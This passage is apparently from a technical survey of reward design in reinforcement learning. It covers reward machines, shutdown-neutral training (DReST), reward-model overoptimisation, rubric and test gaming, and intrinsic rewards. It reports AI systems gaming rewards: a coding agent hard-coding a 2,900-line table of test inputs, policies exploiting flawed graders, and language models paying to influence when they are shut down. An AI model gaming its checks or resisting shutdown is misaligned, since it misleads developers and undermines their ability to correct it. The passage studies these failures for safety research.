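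The machine can also speed up learning. *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (Corazza, Gavran and Neider, 2025) describes a method that uses each step to update the agent's estimates for every internal state of the machine. The agent can then take a single step from cell 1 to cell 2 and learn how good that move is both before and after the touch.

Corazza and colleagues study how to infer a machine from noisy rewards. In their main example, an agent has to find equipment, then ore, and then a market, where the price varies. A program that tries to infer an ordinary machine from these rewards either finds none that fits or builds a huge one that treats every price fluctuation as meaningful. Their machines assign each move a range of possible rewards instead of a single number. Their program looks for the smallest such machine that fits the agent's experience, but it must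 be given a limit on the size of the noise in advance.

Writing a machine by hand is tedious for complicated goals, so Adalat and Belardinelli (2025), in *Expressive Temporal Specifications for Reward Monitoring*, build one automatically from a formula in temporal logic. In the corridor, the formula would be that the agent must not reach cell 3 until it has touched cell 0. Earlier systems of this kind usually gave a reward only once the formula was fully true. Adalat and Belardinelli let conditions be true to a degree between 0 and 1 and base the reward on the degree to which the formula has been satisfied so far. In their experiments, the graded rewards did at least as well as the yes-or-no version, and better in some environments. Since the graded reward isn't potential-based shaping, a designer would still have to check that the agent can't gain from partial success.

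Adding memory to the state gives the agent more states to learn about. Ten independent bits of memory multiply the number of states by 1,024, and if the state holds the entire past, the agent may never see the same state twice.

### When the state is the whole text

Language models already have a state of this kind, the whole text so far, so any reward computed from that text is Markovian. A reward model can check whether an answer contradicts itself, whether a proof introduces a lemma before using it, or whether an assistant asked for permission before deleting a file. The hospital robot's problem doesn't arise because the text still includes the first choice.

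The result on risk also does not apply to text generation. Skalse and Abate note that if an environment branches like a tree, so that each state can be reached by only one path, a reward can express any transformation of the return. Text branches this way, so an engineer who wants the model to be cautious about its score can take the square root of the final score.

Some of the contrast remains, however. The text doesn't include earlier conversations unless someone adds them. If an agent runs commands on a server, the text doesn't fully describe the server's state. An agent that works for days may also have to shorten or drop old text. Modal goals are still difficult, since a transcript of what a user did doesn't necessarily show what else the user could have done.

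### Goals about how an outcome comes about

History matters for alignment when people care how an outcome came about. Suppose an AI system reorganises a hospital's budget. The final accounts could be identical whether the managers approved every change or the system locked them out and restored their access at the end. A reward that depends only on the final accounts gives both cases the same score.

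Whether the managers approved each change beforehand is a fact about history, so a log can record it. But the managers are in control only if they could also have stopped the system at any point, even if they never tried. Because this condition concerns what could have happened, a complete log of what did happen wouldn't be enough. A reward for it would need some model of what the managers are able to do.

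In his work on shutdown, Elliott Thornley uses history in an unusual way, by proposing agents that have preferences only between runs of the same length. Such an agent prefers three coins in ten steps to two coins in ten steps, but has no preference between a ten-step run and a twenty-step run. In *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, Thornley (2025) proves that, under some further conditions, the agent is neutral about length, meaning that it never gives up anything it values to make one length more likely than another. Resisting shutdown is usually an attempt to make a longer run more likely, so a neutral agent shouldn't give up anything it values to do it.

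No ordinary reward represents these preferences, because returns are numbers, any two numbers can be compared, and these preferences violate completeness. Lacking a preference is different from being indifferent. An indifferent agent would choose the longer run as soon as someone added a coin to it, while this agent would still have no preference.

In *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024) therefore train agents to choose the length of a run at random, which would indicate that the agent lacks a preference between lengths. They use a reward called DReST ("discounted reward for same-length trajectories"). The agent does the same task several times, and the reward for a run shrinks if the agent chose that length earlier in the series.

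In a simplified example, an agent does two runs, each worth 1, but the second loses 10% if it is the same length as the first. An agent that always chooses the long run gets 1.9. One that picks the length by coin toss repeats itself half the time and gets 1.95 on average, which is the best possible without memory of the first run. An agent with that memory could deliberately switch lengths and get 2. The usual fix, putting the history into the state, would defeat the purpose here because it would give the agent that memory. The reward has to depend on earlier runs that the agent can't see, which may be hard to ensure for agents that keep notes between tasks.

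The 2024 experiments measured neutrality and usefulness. Neutrality is the entropy of the agent's choice of length, −Σ p log₂ p, where p is the probability of each length. With two lengths, it is 1 for an even split and about 0.47 for a 90–10 split. Usefulness is the average share of coins the agent collects, out of the most it could collect for the length it chose. Simple agents on small grids learned to be both useful and neutral.

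*Towards Shutdownable Agents* (Cullen, Garland and colleagues, 2026) extended this to neural networks and language models. On test grids, agents trained with DReST scored 11% or 18% higher on Usefulness than ordinary agents, depending on the training algorithm. The paper also tested two fine-tuned language models in a new kind of situation, where the models could pay to influence when shutdown happened. The average probability of doing so fell from 0.62 to 0.30 for a Qwen model and from 0.42 to 0.23 for a Llama model. The share of prompts on which influencing shutdown was the most likely choice fell from more than half to 1% or less. However, a model that chooses each option in proportion to its probability would still pay to influence shutdown in roughly a quarter of cases.

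*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) argues that even a perfectly neutral agent achieves less than an ordinary one. In its example, a run lasts two steps unless the agent presses a button that adds three more, and only the longer run gives it time to collect both coins. An ordinary agent presses the button. A neutral one does so half the time, so if the short run yields one coin, it averages 1.5 coins instead of 2. If the long run yielded 100 coins, it would average 50.5 instead of 100. Its Usefulness would be perfect in both cases, because the measure compares each run only with others of the same length. The gains of 11% and 18% therefore don't show that the agents collected more coins overall, and Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that their measure differs from everyday usefulness.

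Thorstad doubts that this drawback is worth accepting. He argues that a request to shut down is evidence that carrying on could be harmful, so an agent that cares about people's preferences would have a reason to comply. But this only helps if training has produced such an agent, which is hard to guarantee. A neutral agent wouldn't need to care about people's preferences to accept shutdown, provided its neutrality carries over to situations unlike those in training.

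## Do hand-written and learned rewards go wrong in different ways?

Engineers can write a reward as a formula, such as minus the distance from cell 3, or fit a model to people's judgements. The two methods tend to produce different errors in the reward, but it isn't obvious that agents trained on these rewards fail in different ways.

### From comparisons to scores

Under the fitting rule given earlier, known as the Bradley–Terry model, the odds that a person prefers reply A to reply B are exp(R(A) − R(B)) to 1, where R is a reply's score. Suppose annotators prefer A to B in 80 of 100 comparisons, and B to a third reply, C, in 60 of 100. These answers are most likely if A scores ln(80/20), or about 1.39, higher than B, and B scores ln(60/40), or about 0.41, higher than C. A then scores about 1.79 higher than C, which implies that people would prefer A to C about 86% of the time, although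 nobody has compared them. In practice, a neural network produces the scores. Engineers adjust it to minimise the sum of −log P over all the annotators' answers, where P is the probability of each answer under the Bradley–Terry model. The network then also scores replies that no annotator has seen.

Several common rewards fall between a formula and a fitted model, including verifiable rewards such as unit tests, reward code written by a language model (as in the lava grid described earlier), and rubrics. A rubric lists weighted criteria for one prompt, and a language model judges whether a reply meets each of them. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) score a reply by adding the weights of the desired features it has and the faults it avoids, then dividing by the total weight. Suppose a rubric for a medical question gives 5 for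 the right dose, 3 for advising a check-up and 2 for not inventing a drug interaction. A reply that gets the dose right and invents no interaction but forgets the check-up scores 0.7.

| Source | Who decides what counts | What scores each output | A typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written formula | A person | The formula | A crash costs less than the progress before it earns |
| Verifiable reward | A person who writes tests or supplies answers | A program | The tests miss a case |
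| Code from a language model | The language model, from a task description | The code | The agent can collect a bonus repeatedly |
| Rubric | A person or a language model | A language model | A half-met criterion gets full credit |
| Reward model | Annotators, through comparisons | The fitted network | An unfamiliar kind of reply gets a high score |

### How experts write rewards

In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) asked 24 experts how they had designed their most recent reward function, and 92% said they had used trial and error. In this process, the designer writes a reward, trains an agent, looks at what it does and revises the reward.

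The researchers studied the consequences in a small game called Hungry Thirsty. The agent moves around a grid with food in one corner and water in another. It can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty at each step. Its task is to avoid being hungry for as many of the 200 steps as possible. A reward function in this game consists of four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not.

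Booth and colleagues trained agents on 5,196 such reward functions and ranked the functions by how well the agents did at the task. They then changed the discount or the learning rate and ranked the functions again. A function's rank under one setting barely predicted its rank under another. The correlations between rankings were between 0.04 and 0.12, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means unrelated ones.

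Changing the learning algorithm had a similar effect. The test used 107 reward functions written by people, all with the right optimal policy at least when food and water were in adjacent corners. One of them averaged about 232,000 steps without hunger over 5,000 episodes with the DDQN algorithm, and 107 steps with A2C. A repeat with 30 runs per algorithm gave a smaller but still clear difference, roughly 139,000 steps against 15,000. A designer who tests with only one algorithm can therefore overfit the reward to it and end up with a reward that does poorly with another.

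They also gave 30 people with training in reinforcement learning, mostly graduate students, an hour to choose a reward, an algorithm and its settings for this game. Of them, 53% submitted a reward whose optimal policy was wrong for at least some placements of the food and water. Nearly all (97%) added shaping, although the available algorithms could learn from the task's own reward.

Of the 22 participants who tried several rewards and submitted one that worked for the easier placements, 15 had discarded a reward that did much better with at least one of three standard algorithms. Booth and colleagues count this as overfitting. The test is rather strict, since a participant may never have intended to use that algorithm.

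The wrong optimal policies mostly had a different cause. When choosing the four numbers, 83% of participants judged how good each situation was in itself, although the agent maximises the sum of rewards over all steps. One participant gave 1 for being neither hungry nor thirsty, 0.3 for being only hungry, −0.35 for being only thirsty and −1 for being both. The optimal policy under these rewards is to stay at the water and drink forever, for about 0.3 per step, even though the ranking looks sensible. If the food is nine steps away and the agent gets there without becoming thirsty, it earns 0.7 more per step than it would at the water for the ten or so steps until thirst sets in, about 7 in total, but then earns 1.3 less per step on the nine steps back, a loss of about 12.

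Published rewards for self-driving cars have the same fault. Knox compares a car that stays parked with one that crashes halfway to its destination. If each step of progress adds 1 to the return and a crash subtracts 1, a car that makes four steps of progress and then crashes gets 3, while the parked car gets 0. Of nine published reward functions that allowed this comparison, seven gave the car that crashes a higher return.

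A larger penalty doesn't necessarily solve the problem. One published reward for crossing intersections gives 1 for getting across and −10 for a collision. Ignoring a small cost per step, a car that crashes in one crossing out of eleven earns the same total reward as one that never sets out. A designer can discover this without training an agent, by adding up the rewards for a few imagined drives. But shaping can make these totals harder to interpret. Knox found shaping in 13 of 19 driving papers, and none of the eight he examined in detail explained which part of the reward was shaping and which part defined the task.

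### An accurate fit with a bad optimum

A reward model can fit nearly all its training data and still have a bad optimal policy. Suppose replies A, B and C have true rewards of 2, 1 and 0. Annotators make 10,000 comparisons, all between A and B except for one between A and C. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the annotator has about a 12% chance of wrongly picking C in that comparison. If that happens, the fitted reward is higher for C than for A, because the model has no other data on C. A policy that maximises the fitted reward then always produces C, and its true reward is 0 instead of 2. The expected loss is about 0.24, and more comparisons between A and B don't reduce it.

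The usual checks wouldn't reveal the problem. The model's ranking of C even matches the annotator's. If the model scores C 2 points above A when C should be 2 points below, the gap is wrong by 4 points. Because this happens in only one comparison out of 10,000, the average error is 0.0004. Once the policy produces only C, the same 4-point error affects every reply.

Underestimates are less dangerous than overestimates. If the reward model underrates a rare reply, the policy learns to avoid it, which is a loss only if that reply was better than the alternatives. But among thousands of rare replies, the reward model is likely to overrate a few by chance, and optimisation pushes the policy towards those.

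In *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023) prove that in one problem with four actions, the policy that maximises the fitted reward loses at least 0.1 on average, however many comparisons there are. In the same problem, a pessimistic policy, which rates each option near the bottom of the range the data allow, has a loss that shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of comparisons.

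In the example, pessimism would lower C's score because it depends on a single comparison. It would also pass over a rare reply that really was the best, so the guarantee holds only if the comparisons cover what a good policy would do. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao argue that the common penalty for straying from the original language model serves a similar purpose.

Another reason accuracy on comparisons is an incomplete guide is that it doesn't measure the size of the gaps between scores. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that learning is slow if a reward model gives almost the same score to all the replies a policy currently produces. This can happen even when the model ranks every pair correctly, so a less accurate model with larger gaps can train the policy faster. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes a related finding. Reward models that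 reason before they give a score beat simpler ones on validation data, but the advantage shrinks and often reverses when a policy trains on their scores.

### Measuring over-optimisation

Most later work starts from a measurement by Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human judgements were too expensive for the experiment, so they used a large "gold" reward model instead. They trained smaller reward models on its preference labels, then optimised replies against the smaller models while tracking the gold model's score. The gold score rose at first and then fell, even though the smaller models' scores kept rising.

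They measured the amount of optimisation by the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, here the optimised policy from the original. The simplest way to optimise is to generate n replies and keep the one with the highest score, which gives a divergence of ln n − (n − 1)/n. If d is the square root of the divergence, the gain in gold score follows

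d(α − βd) for choosing the best of n replies, and
d(α − β ln d) for reinforcement learning.

The constants α and β depend on the reward model and the method. If α = 1 and β = 0.25, for example, choosing the best of about 150 replies gives d = 2 and a gain of 1, the highest possible with these values. Choosing the best of about 22,000 raises d to 3 but lowers the gain to 0.75.

Larger reward models and more data improved gold scores. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models did little better than chance. Penalizing the divergence had much the same effect as stopping early, though Gao and colleagues warn that this may depend on the training settings.

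The limit on divergence only partly helps with the overrated reply C. If the original policy produces C once in 10,000 replies, producing it every time requires a divergence of ln 10,000, or about 9.2. A limit of 4 would still let the policy produce C about half the time.

The same pattern appears in methods that adjust the language model directly from comparisons, without training a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula for reinforcement learning also fits these methods well, using GPT-4's preferences in place of the gold score. Correcting for the length of replies didn't remove the decline and may have made it worse.

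Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, measured how much more data helps. They used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. In a simplified model of the problem, they prove that the gain over the original policy is at most

σ√(2 × min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)}),

where σ is the spread of true rewards among replies, K the allowed divergence, M the number of comparisons, and p the share of all replies that are relevant to a given prompt. Whichever of the two terms is smaller sets the limit. Moving further from the original policy stops helping once K exceeds roughly the logarithm of the relevant data.

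In experiments by Aouad and colleagues, the best achievable gain grew roughly with √(ln M), where M is the number of comparisons. Growth in proportion to ln M fitted almost as well, while growth with M or √M fitted much worse. If the gain is proportional to √(ln M), doubling it requires raising the number of comparisons to the fourth power, for example from a thousand to a trillion. As in the 2022 work, the labels came from a model instead of people. The experiments also reweighted or selected replies from a fixed pool instead of training a policy, so a policy that learns to write new kinds of replies might behave differently.

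### Passing the check without doing the task

Fixed checks avoid the noise of human comparisons, but they cover only what their writer thought to test. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave coding agents 30 programming tasks, from a small parser to an operating-system kernel. The agents could run visible tests of individual features as often as they liked. Hidden tests combined the same features without adding any requirements. For a database, a visible test might join two tables, while a hidden test might join them, then group and filter the result.

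All the models passed nearly all the visible tests, but they often did much worse on the hidden ones. The 90th percentile of the gap between visible and hidden results grew by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in program size, although the gap varied widely among programs of similar size. In the most blatant case, an agent asked to write a compiler produced a 2,900-line table that recognised the test inputs.

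Zhao and colleagues call the whole gap reward hacking, which seems too broad, because an agent that honestly implements each feature but can't make them work together also fails the hidden tests. Still, a developer who saw only the visible results would be misled in both cases. Giving the agents more attempts to improve their code didn't reliably close the gap, and in some settings it widened.

Rubrics can fail because the grader misapplies a criterion or because the criteria leave something out. Mahmoud and colleagues separated these causes by training a language model on medical and science questions, once with a weak grader and once with a strong one. Three stronger models then regraded the replies. Every 25 training steps, the researchers counted the criteria that the training grader had newly credited but all three regraders rejected.

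With the weak grader, the share of new credits that were wrong rose during training from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science questions. With the strong grader, the share stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend. The weak grader made about seven times as many errors as the strong one, but both made the same kinds of errors in similar proportions. For example, both gave full credit for a two-part criterion when the reply met only one part.

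The strong grader didn't make up for gaps in the rubric. When the three regraders applied the rubric, they rated the trained medical model above the original on 85.8% of prompts. When they judged overall quality without the rubric, they rated the original higher on 78.4%. The trained model's replies were more complete but less accurate, less relevant and much less concise. About 90% of the rubric weight rewarded including something, and only 8.6% rewarded being correct or leaving something out. The regraders are language models and could share blind spots. Mahmoud and colleagues ran each setting only once and haven't shown that the imbalance in the weights caused the decline in quality.

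### Do more capable agents exploit rewards more?

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) wrote nine flawed rewards for four simulated environments and trained agents of different sizes on them. Some rewards gave a consideration the wrong weight, some measured the wrong quantity, and some measured the right quantity over too small an area. For five of the nine rewards, more capable agents did worse on the true reward, and in four of these cases performance dropped suddenly at a certain size.

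In one simulation of cars merging onto a highway, the intended goal is a short average commute, but the reward is the average speed of all the cars. Small networks learn to merge with only a slight disturbance to the traffic. Larger networks stop the merging car on the ramp, which raises the average speed because the many cars on the highway don't have to slow down, but leaves the passengers on the ramp stuck. In most of the experiments, the flawed reward and the true one were strongly correlated on ordinary behaviour, but this did not prevent such failures.

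Later results don't show a consistent effect of capability. In *SpecBench*, stronger models had smaller gaps between visible and hidden tests. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also found less hacking in larger models that answer questions about images, but the largest, trained on an improved reward, still had a hacking rate of 11.9%. Mahmoud and colleagues found that models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters exploited the weak grader to about the same extent.

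These results may be compatible, because greater capability seems most dangerous when the intended behaviour can't get the top score. In *SpecBench*, a program that works as intended can pass every visible test, so a better programmer has less need for a shortcut. In the traffic simulation, merging properly scores less than blocking the ramp, and a better optimiser is more likely to discover that.

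Pan and colleagues also worried that sudden drops come with little warning. Three of their four cases came from traffic simulations, so it's unclear how common such drops are. *SimHack* (2026) suggests some warning is possible. It uses earlier training runs to predict when detectable hacking will begin in a new one, and its predictions captured the effects of changing the model size, learning rate and prompt order. The method is better at comparing the risk of different training plans than at reproducing a run exactly, and it covers only hacking that a detector can recognise.

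### Where the errors are and whether the agent reaches them

A learning algorithm receives only the numbers that a reward function produces, so two reward functions with the same values give the same training, whether they were hand-written or learned. The source can matter only through the errors it tends to introduce, and an error does harm only if optimisation leads the system to behaviour that the reward function scores wrongly.

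The experiments fit this view. Pan and colleagues used hand-written rewards and Gao and colleagues used fitted ones, but in both cases the score could rise while the intended result got worse. Four of the nine flawed hand-written formulas didn't make the intended result worse, presumably because the agents could raise their scores without giving up the true goal. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, likewise argues that a reward model must be reliable wherever optimisation takes the policy, not just fit existing labels well.

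Knowing whether a reward was hand-written or learned still helps a designer look for its errors. Errors in a formula usually come from something its writer left out or weighted badly. Collecting more experience doesn't remove them, but adding up the rewards for a few imagined runs can expose them before training. Errors in a fitted model are more likely where comparisons were scarce, and nobody has a list of those places. Finding these errors usually means watching what the policy starts to produce and asking people to judge it. The designer may then have to refit the reward during training.

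Rubrics need both kinds of repair. On medical questions, training with the weak grader lowered overall quality by 2.26 points on a seven-point scale, and training with the strong grader lowered it by 0.95. The strong grader prevented more than half of the decline, but it couldn't penalise faults that the rubric didn't cover.

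## What changes when the agent generates its own reward?

Reward models and unit tests score an agent's output from outside. An agent can also compute a reward from something internal, such as how badly it predicted the last observation or how low its battery is. People call such rewards intrinsic, but the word has two senses. It can mean that the reward comes from inside the agent, or that the reward helps the agent learn and isn't part of the task.

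### Hunger and curiosity

Animals show that where a reward is generated doesn't determine its purpose. Singh, Lewis and colleagues (2010) point out in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* that all of an animal's reward signals come from inside its body. That includes the reward from food, which is the textbook example of an extrinsic reward and also depends on how full the animal already is.

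Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin (2025), in *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning*, give a formula for rewards of this kind. The body has preferred levels of water, salt, heat and so on. The drive, d, measures how far the body is from these levels, and the reward for an event is the amount by which it reduces the drive:

r = d(before) − d(after)

If an animal is 4 units short of water, drinking 3 units earns a reward of 3. Drinking another 3 leaves it 2 units over instead of 1 unit short, for a reward of −1. Without a discount, the rewards would add up to the starting deviation minus the final one, so an animal that stayed thirsty all day and drank in the evening would earn as much as one that drank in the morning. Yoshida and colleagues show that with a discount, the behaviour with the smallest discounted sum of deviations earns the highest return. The body computes this reward, but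 the reward still defines the task of staying close to the preferred levels.

Curiosity also comes from inside the animal, but its benefits are less direct. Singh and colleagues cite experiments in which hungry rats explored unfamiliar places instead of eating, and monkeys pressed a bar for a chance to look out of a window. Animals seem to have evolved to find exploring rewarding because it taught them things that later helped them survive. In this view, food and curiosity differ only in how directly the rewarded behaviour contributes to reproduction. An older theory held that animals learn to like exploring because it leads to food, but children explore very soon after birth, before they could have learned much of a connection. Exploring also stays appealing without further pairing with food, whereas the appeal of a learned association would fade.

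An artificial agent's designer can say what the task is, which makes it easier to classify rewards by purpose. Zheng, Oh and colleagues (2020), in *What Can Learned Intrinsic Rewards Capture?*, call a reward extrinsic if it defines the task and intrinsic if it serves to improve learning. By this definition, a bonus for getting closer to a goal is intrinsic, even if the environment's code computes it from the agent's position.

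### One reward to judge the agent and another to guide it

In standard practice, Sorg (2011), in *The Optimal Reward Problem*, notes, a single reward function both evaluates the agent and guides its behaviour. The designer can use two functions instead. The optimal reward problem is to choose the agent's reward R so that the resulting behaviour scores as high as possible on the designer's own measure:

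R* = arg max E[U(h)]

Here h is the history that an agent guided by R produces, U is the designer's return for that history, and the maximum is over all candidate rewards. Singh, Lewis and Barto first proposed the framework in 2009 in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, with evolution as the designer. If the candidates include the designer's own reward, the best candidate can't do worse than that reward. It can do better if the agent has limitations that a different reward makes up for.

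In one experiment, Singh, Lewis, Barto and Sorg put an agent in a small grid with three dead-end corridors and a worm at the end of one. When the agent eats the worm, a new one appears at the end of another corridor. The agent sees a worm only when they are in the same cell, and its observations don't include which ends it has already checked. It plans far ahead, but its learned model treats the current observation as the full state.

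The designer wants the agent to eat as many worms as possible in 10,000 steps. The candidate rewards combine a reward for eating with a recency bonus of 1 − 1/c, where c is the number of steps since the agent last made the same move in the same situation. The table gives averages over 200 runs.

| Agent's reward | Weight on eating | Weight on recency bonus | Worms eaten |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (random moves) | 0 | 0 | 60.5 |
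| Designer's own reward | 1 | 0 | 1.1 |
| Best reward found | 0.147 | 0.989 | 408.7 |

The agent that received reward only for eating ate almost nothing. It expected worms where it had found them before and got stuck, so even moving at random worked better. With the recency bonus, the agent kept visiting all three corridors. Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010) ran a longer version of the experiment in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness* and compared the agent that had the bonus with one that kept track of the corridors it had checked. The agent with the bonus ate about 65% as many worms, so the bonus made up for much but not all of the missing memory.

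Sorg and colleagues also let the agent see the worm and varied how many steps ahead it could plan. The recency bonus helped at intermediate planning depths, sometimes as much as planning two steps further. At a depth of eight or more, the agent could always plan a path to the worm, and no other reward did better than the designer's own.

The best reward can also depend on how long the agent has to learn. In another grid, a worm is worth 0.04 to the designer and a fish is worth 1, but to catch a fish the agent has to carry a worm across the grid without eating it. Sorg found that for lifetimes of up to 25,000 steps, the best reward produced an agent that ate almost only worms, while for lifetimes of 26,000 steps or more, it produced one that fished. The value of each food to the designer stayed the same, but only the longer lifetimes gave the agent enough time to learn to fish and benefit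 from it.

Potential-based shaping can't make up for all of these limitations, because it doesn't change the optimal policy and its influence disappears as the agent learns. The worm-eating agent needs a lasting bonus because it has to keep exploring its whole life.

### Learning the reward itself

These experiments found good rewards by trying many candidates. In *Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent*, Sorg, Lewis and Singh (2010) instead adjusted the reward gradually while the agent was running. Zheng and colleagues used a neural network as the reward function and gave it the agent's entire history as input. They trained the network over many simulated lifetimes by calculating how a small change in the reward would affect the agent's learning and, through it, the total task reward the agent collected.

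In one of their tests, a goal stays hidden in the same place for 200 episodes. A useful reward has to send the agent to unvisited places until it finds the goal, and then back to the goal in every later episode. A bonus that depends only on the current episode couldn't do this. The learned rewards also worked for other kinds of agents and after changes in how the environment behaved, whereas policies transferred directly did not generalise well. However, a transferred policy affects behaviour at once, while a new agent has to learn from a reward first.

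*Behavior Alignment via Reward Function Optimization* (Gupta, Chandak and colleagues, 2023) describes a related method in which the designer supplies a bonus that may be wrong. The method learns how to weight the bonus against the task reward, and it scores each combination by how well the resulting policy does at the task. If the bonus hurts performance, the method can reduce its weight to zero. It doesn't protect against a bad task reward, because it uses that reward to measure performance.

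### Novelty, prediction error and the noisy television

A visit-count bonus can be as simple as 1/(n + 1), where n is how often the agent has already made the move in that state. The first time then earns 1, the tenth 0.1 and the hundredth 0.01. Counting is less useful when the agent rarely sees exactly the same thing twice, as with camera images, so designers often use the squared error of a learned model's prediction instead:

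bonus = (observation − prediction)²

As the model learns how some part of the world works, its errors there shrink and the agent moves on.

This fails if some part of the world is random. Suppose cell 0 of our corridor contains a television that shows black (0) or white (1) at random. The best prediction is 0.5, which is wrong by 0.5 every time, so the bonus stays at 0.25 however long the agent watches. With a discount of 0.9, pushing against the wall in cell 0 forever is worth 2.5, while walking to the goal is worth 0.81. Multiplying the bonus by 0.3 would make walking to the goal the better choice, but it would also weaken the bonus where it is useful, and a longer corridor would need a smaller weight.

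A reward based on visit counts avoids the problem with this television, since both pictures soon become familiar. It wouldn't help if the television had so many channels that no picture ever repeated. Rewarding accurate predictions has the opposite problem, because the agent can earn reward by staying in front of a blank wall, which is easy to predict.

Sorg and colleagues found a case where a penalty for a poor model worked better than a bonus. Their agent had to pass between two corners of a grid with a dark room in the middle, where its sensor couldn't distinguish two neighbouring cells. Under the designer's reward, it kept entering and leaving the room on the same side, because its model predicted that it would sometimes come out on the other. The best reward they found included a large penalty for being where the model was unreliable. With this reward, the agent walked around the room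 and ate 0.0895 worms per step, up from 0.0138. The best agent that avoids the room eats 0.0903. A rounded version of this reward also worked in a grid with a strong fan instead of a dark room.

Their measure of how poor a model is averages errors with their signs, so the television wouldn't produce a high score. A model that gives white a probability of 0.5 is wrong by +0.5 when white appears and −0.5 when it doesn't, and these errors cancel over time. A model that is consistently wrong in one direction keeps a large average error.

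### Shaping over what the agent knows

Lidayan, Dennis and Russell (2024), in *BAMDP Shaping*, explain these successes and failures by including everything the agent has experienced in the state. The state is then a pair (s, h), where s is the physical situation and h is the history so far. Its value V under the best possible way of learning has two parts:

V(s, h) = [V(s, h) − V(s, h₀)] + V(s, h₀)

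Here h₀ is the agent's initial history, before it has learned anything. The part in brackets is the value of the information gathered, and the rest is the value of being in that place under the agent's initial beliefs. Searching an empty branch of a maze has positive information value because it leaves a smaller area to search. Watching the television has none because nothing the agent sees there helps it earn more reward later. A prediction-error bonus therefore works only when surprise comes with useful information, and otherwise misleads the agent.

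The shaping theorem also applies to this larger state. Each history h has a potential φ(h), and the bonus for a step is γφ(new history) − φ(old history). In the corridor, φ can be the number of different cells the agent has visited since training began. The first step from cell 0 to cell 1 then earns a bonus of 0.9 × 2 − 1 = 0.8. Going straight back earns 0.9 × 2 − 2 = −0.2, because it adds no new cell. Once the agent has visited all four cells, every action earns 0.9 × 4 − 4 = −0.4.

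Lidayan and colleagues prove that, with such bonuses, any potential over histories preserves the best way of learning, judged by the reward an agent collects over its whole life, including while it explores. This matters for systems that train one agent to learn new tasks well. They also prove that if the potential never falls and has an upper limit, an ordinary learner can't settle on a policy that maximises the total with the bonus but does worse at the task. This is because such a potential must eventually level off. In the corridor, every move then earns the same bonus.

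This treats all of training as one long history. If a program instead counted each episode separately, a constant −0.4 per step could encourage an agent to end episodes early, and the designer would again need to be careful with end states. The guarantee also doesn't limit how long the agent might watch the television before the potential levels off. Lidayan and colleagues show how to convert a prediction-error bonus to this form. They report that a bonus they designed this way improved exploration without reward hacking on a standard task, driving an underpowered car up a hill.

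### Taking the bonus back at the end

In *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (2024), Forbes and colleagues convert existing bonuses more directly. The agent receives its usual bonuses during an episode, and the program subtracts them all on the last step. Suppose an agent earns a bonus of 1 on each of the first two steps of a three-step episode. With a discount of 0.9, the bonuses add 1 + 0.9 = 1.9 to its return. The last reward is multiplied by 0.81, so the program subtracts 1.9 / 0.81, or about 2.35. The bonuses then add nothing to any policy's return, so the optimal policies stay the same.

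The final deduction can be very large. In a 500-step episode with a discount of 0.99, a bonus of 1 on the first step leads to a deduction of about 150 on the last. The normalised version, which *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) also describes, first subtracts an estimate of the average bonus from each bonus, so positive and negative amounts partly cancel during the episode.

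A bonus that is always deducted later can help some learners but not others. Gupta and colleagues prove that potential-based shaping leaves the average update unchanged in basic policy-gradient methods, which make an action more likely according to the rewards that follow it, and that it can make the updates noisier. By contrast, an agent that learns value estimates step by step can respond to a bonus before it has learned to expect the deduction. In the experiments in *Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation* (2024), Forbes and colleagues found that the conversion prevented reward hacking and sometimes sped up training.

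The proof requires that a bonus not depend on the agent's later actions. The main exception that *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* names is empowerment, which roughly rewards an agent for being in states where its future actions can have a large effect. A safety researcher might particularly want to neutralise this bonus, because an agent that pursued it for its own sake would seek influence over its surroundings.

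### Language models that score their own answers

Some recent methods for training language models reward the model for agreeing with itself instead of for matching an answer key. The model attempts each question several times, a program treats the most common answer as correct, and each attempt earns 1 if it matches that answer and 0 if it doesn't. Another option is to reward confidence, for example by giving the model a higher reward when its next-word probabilities are more concentrated on a few words.

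Suppose a model has a 65% chance of answering each of 70 questions correctly and a 15% chance on each of 30 harder ones, so its average accuracy on a single attempt is 50%. If its most common answer is right on the easier questions and wrong on the harder ones, training it toward its own most common answer can raise accuracy to 70% without anyone supplying the correct answers. But this also makes the model consistently wrong on the 30 harder questions, which it used to get right occasionally. Accuracy can rise above 70% only if what the model learns on some questions changes its most common answer on others.

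The reward also has a much worse optimum, because a model that answers "0" to every question always agrees with itself and gets the full reward. Early in training, when most majority answers are correct, agreement rewards nearly the same attempts as an answer key would, so the problem may not show. The agreement score keeps rising whether the model is improving or collapsing onto one answer, and engineers can tell which is happening only by checking against outside answers. They can stop the constant answer from earning the full reward by collecting the votes once, from the original model, and keeping them fixed, but the model would still be rewarded for matching the 30 wrong majorities.

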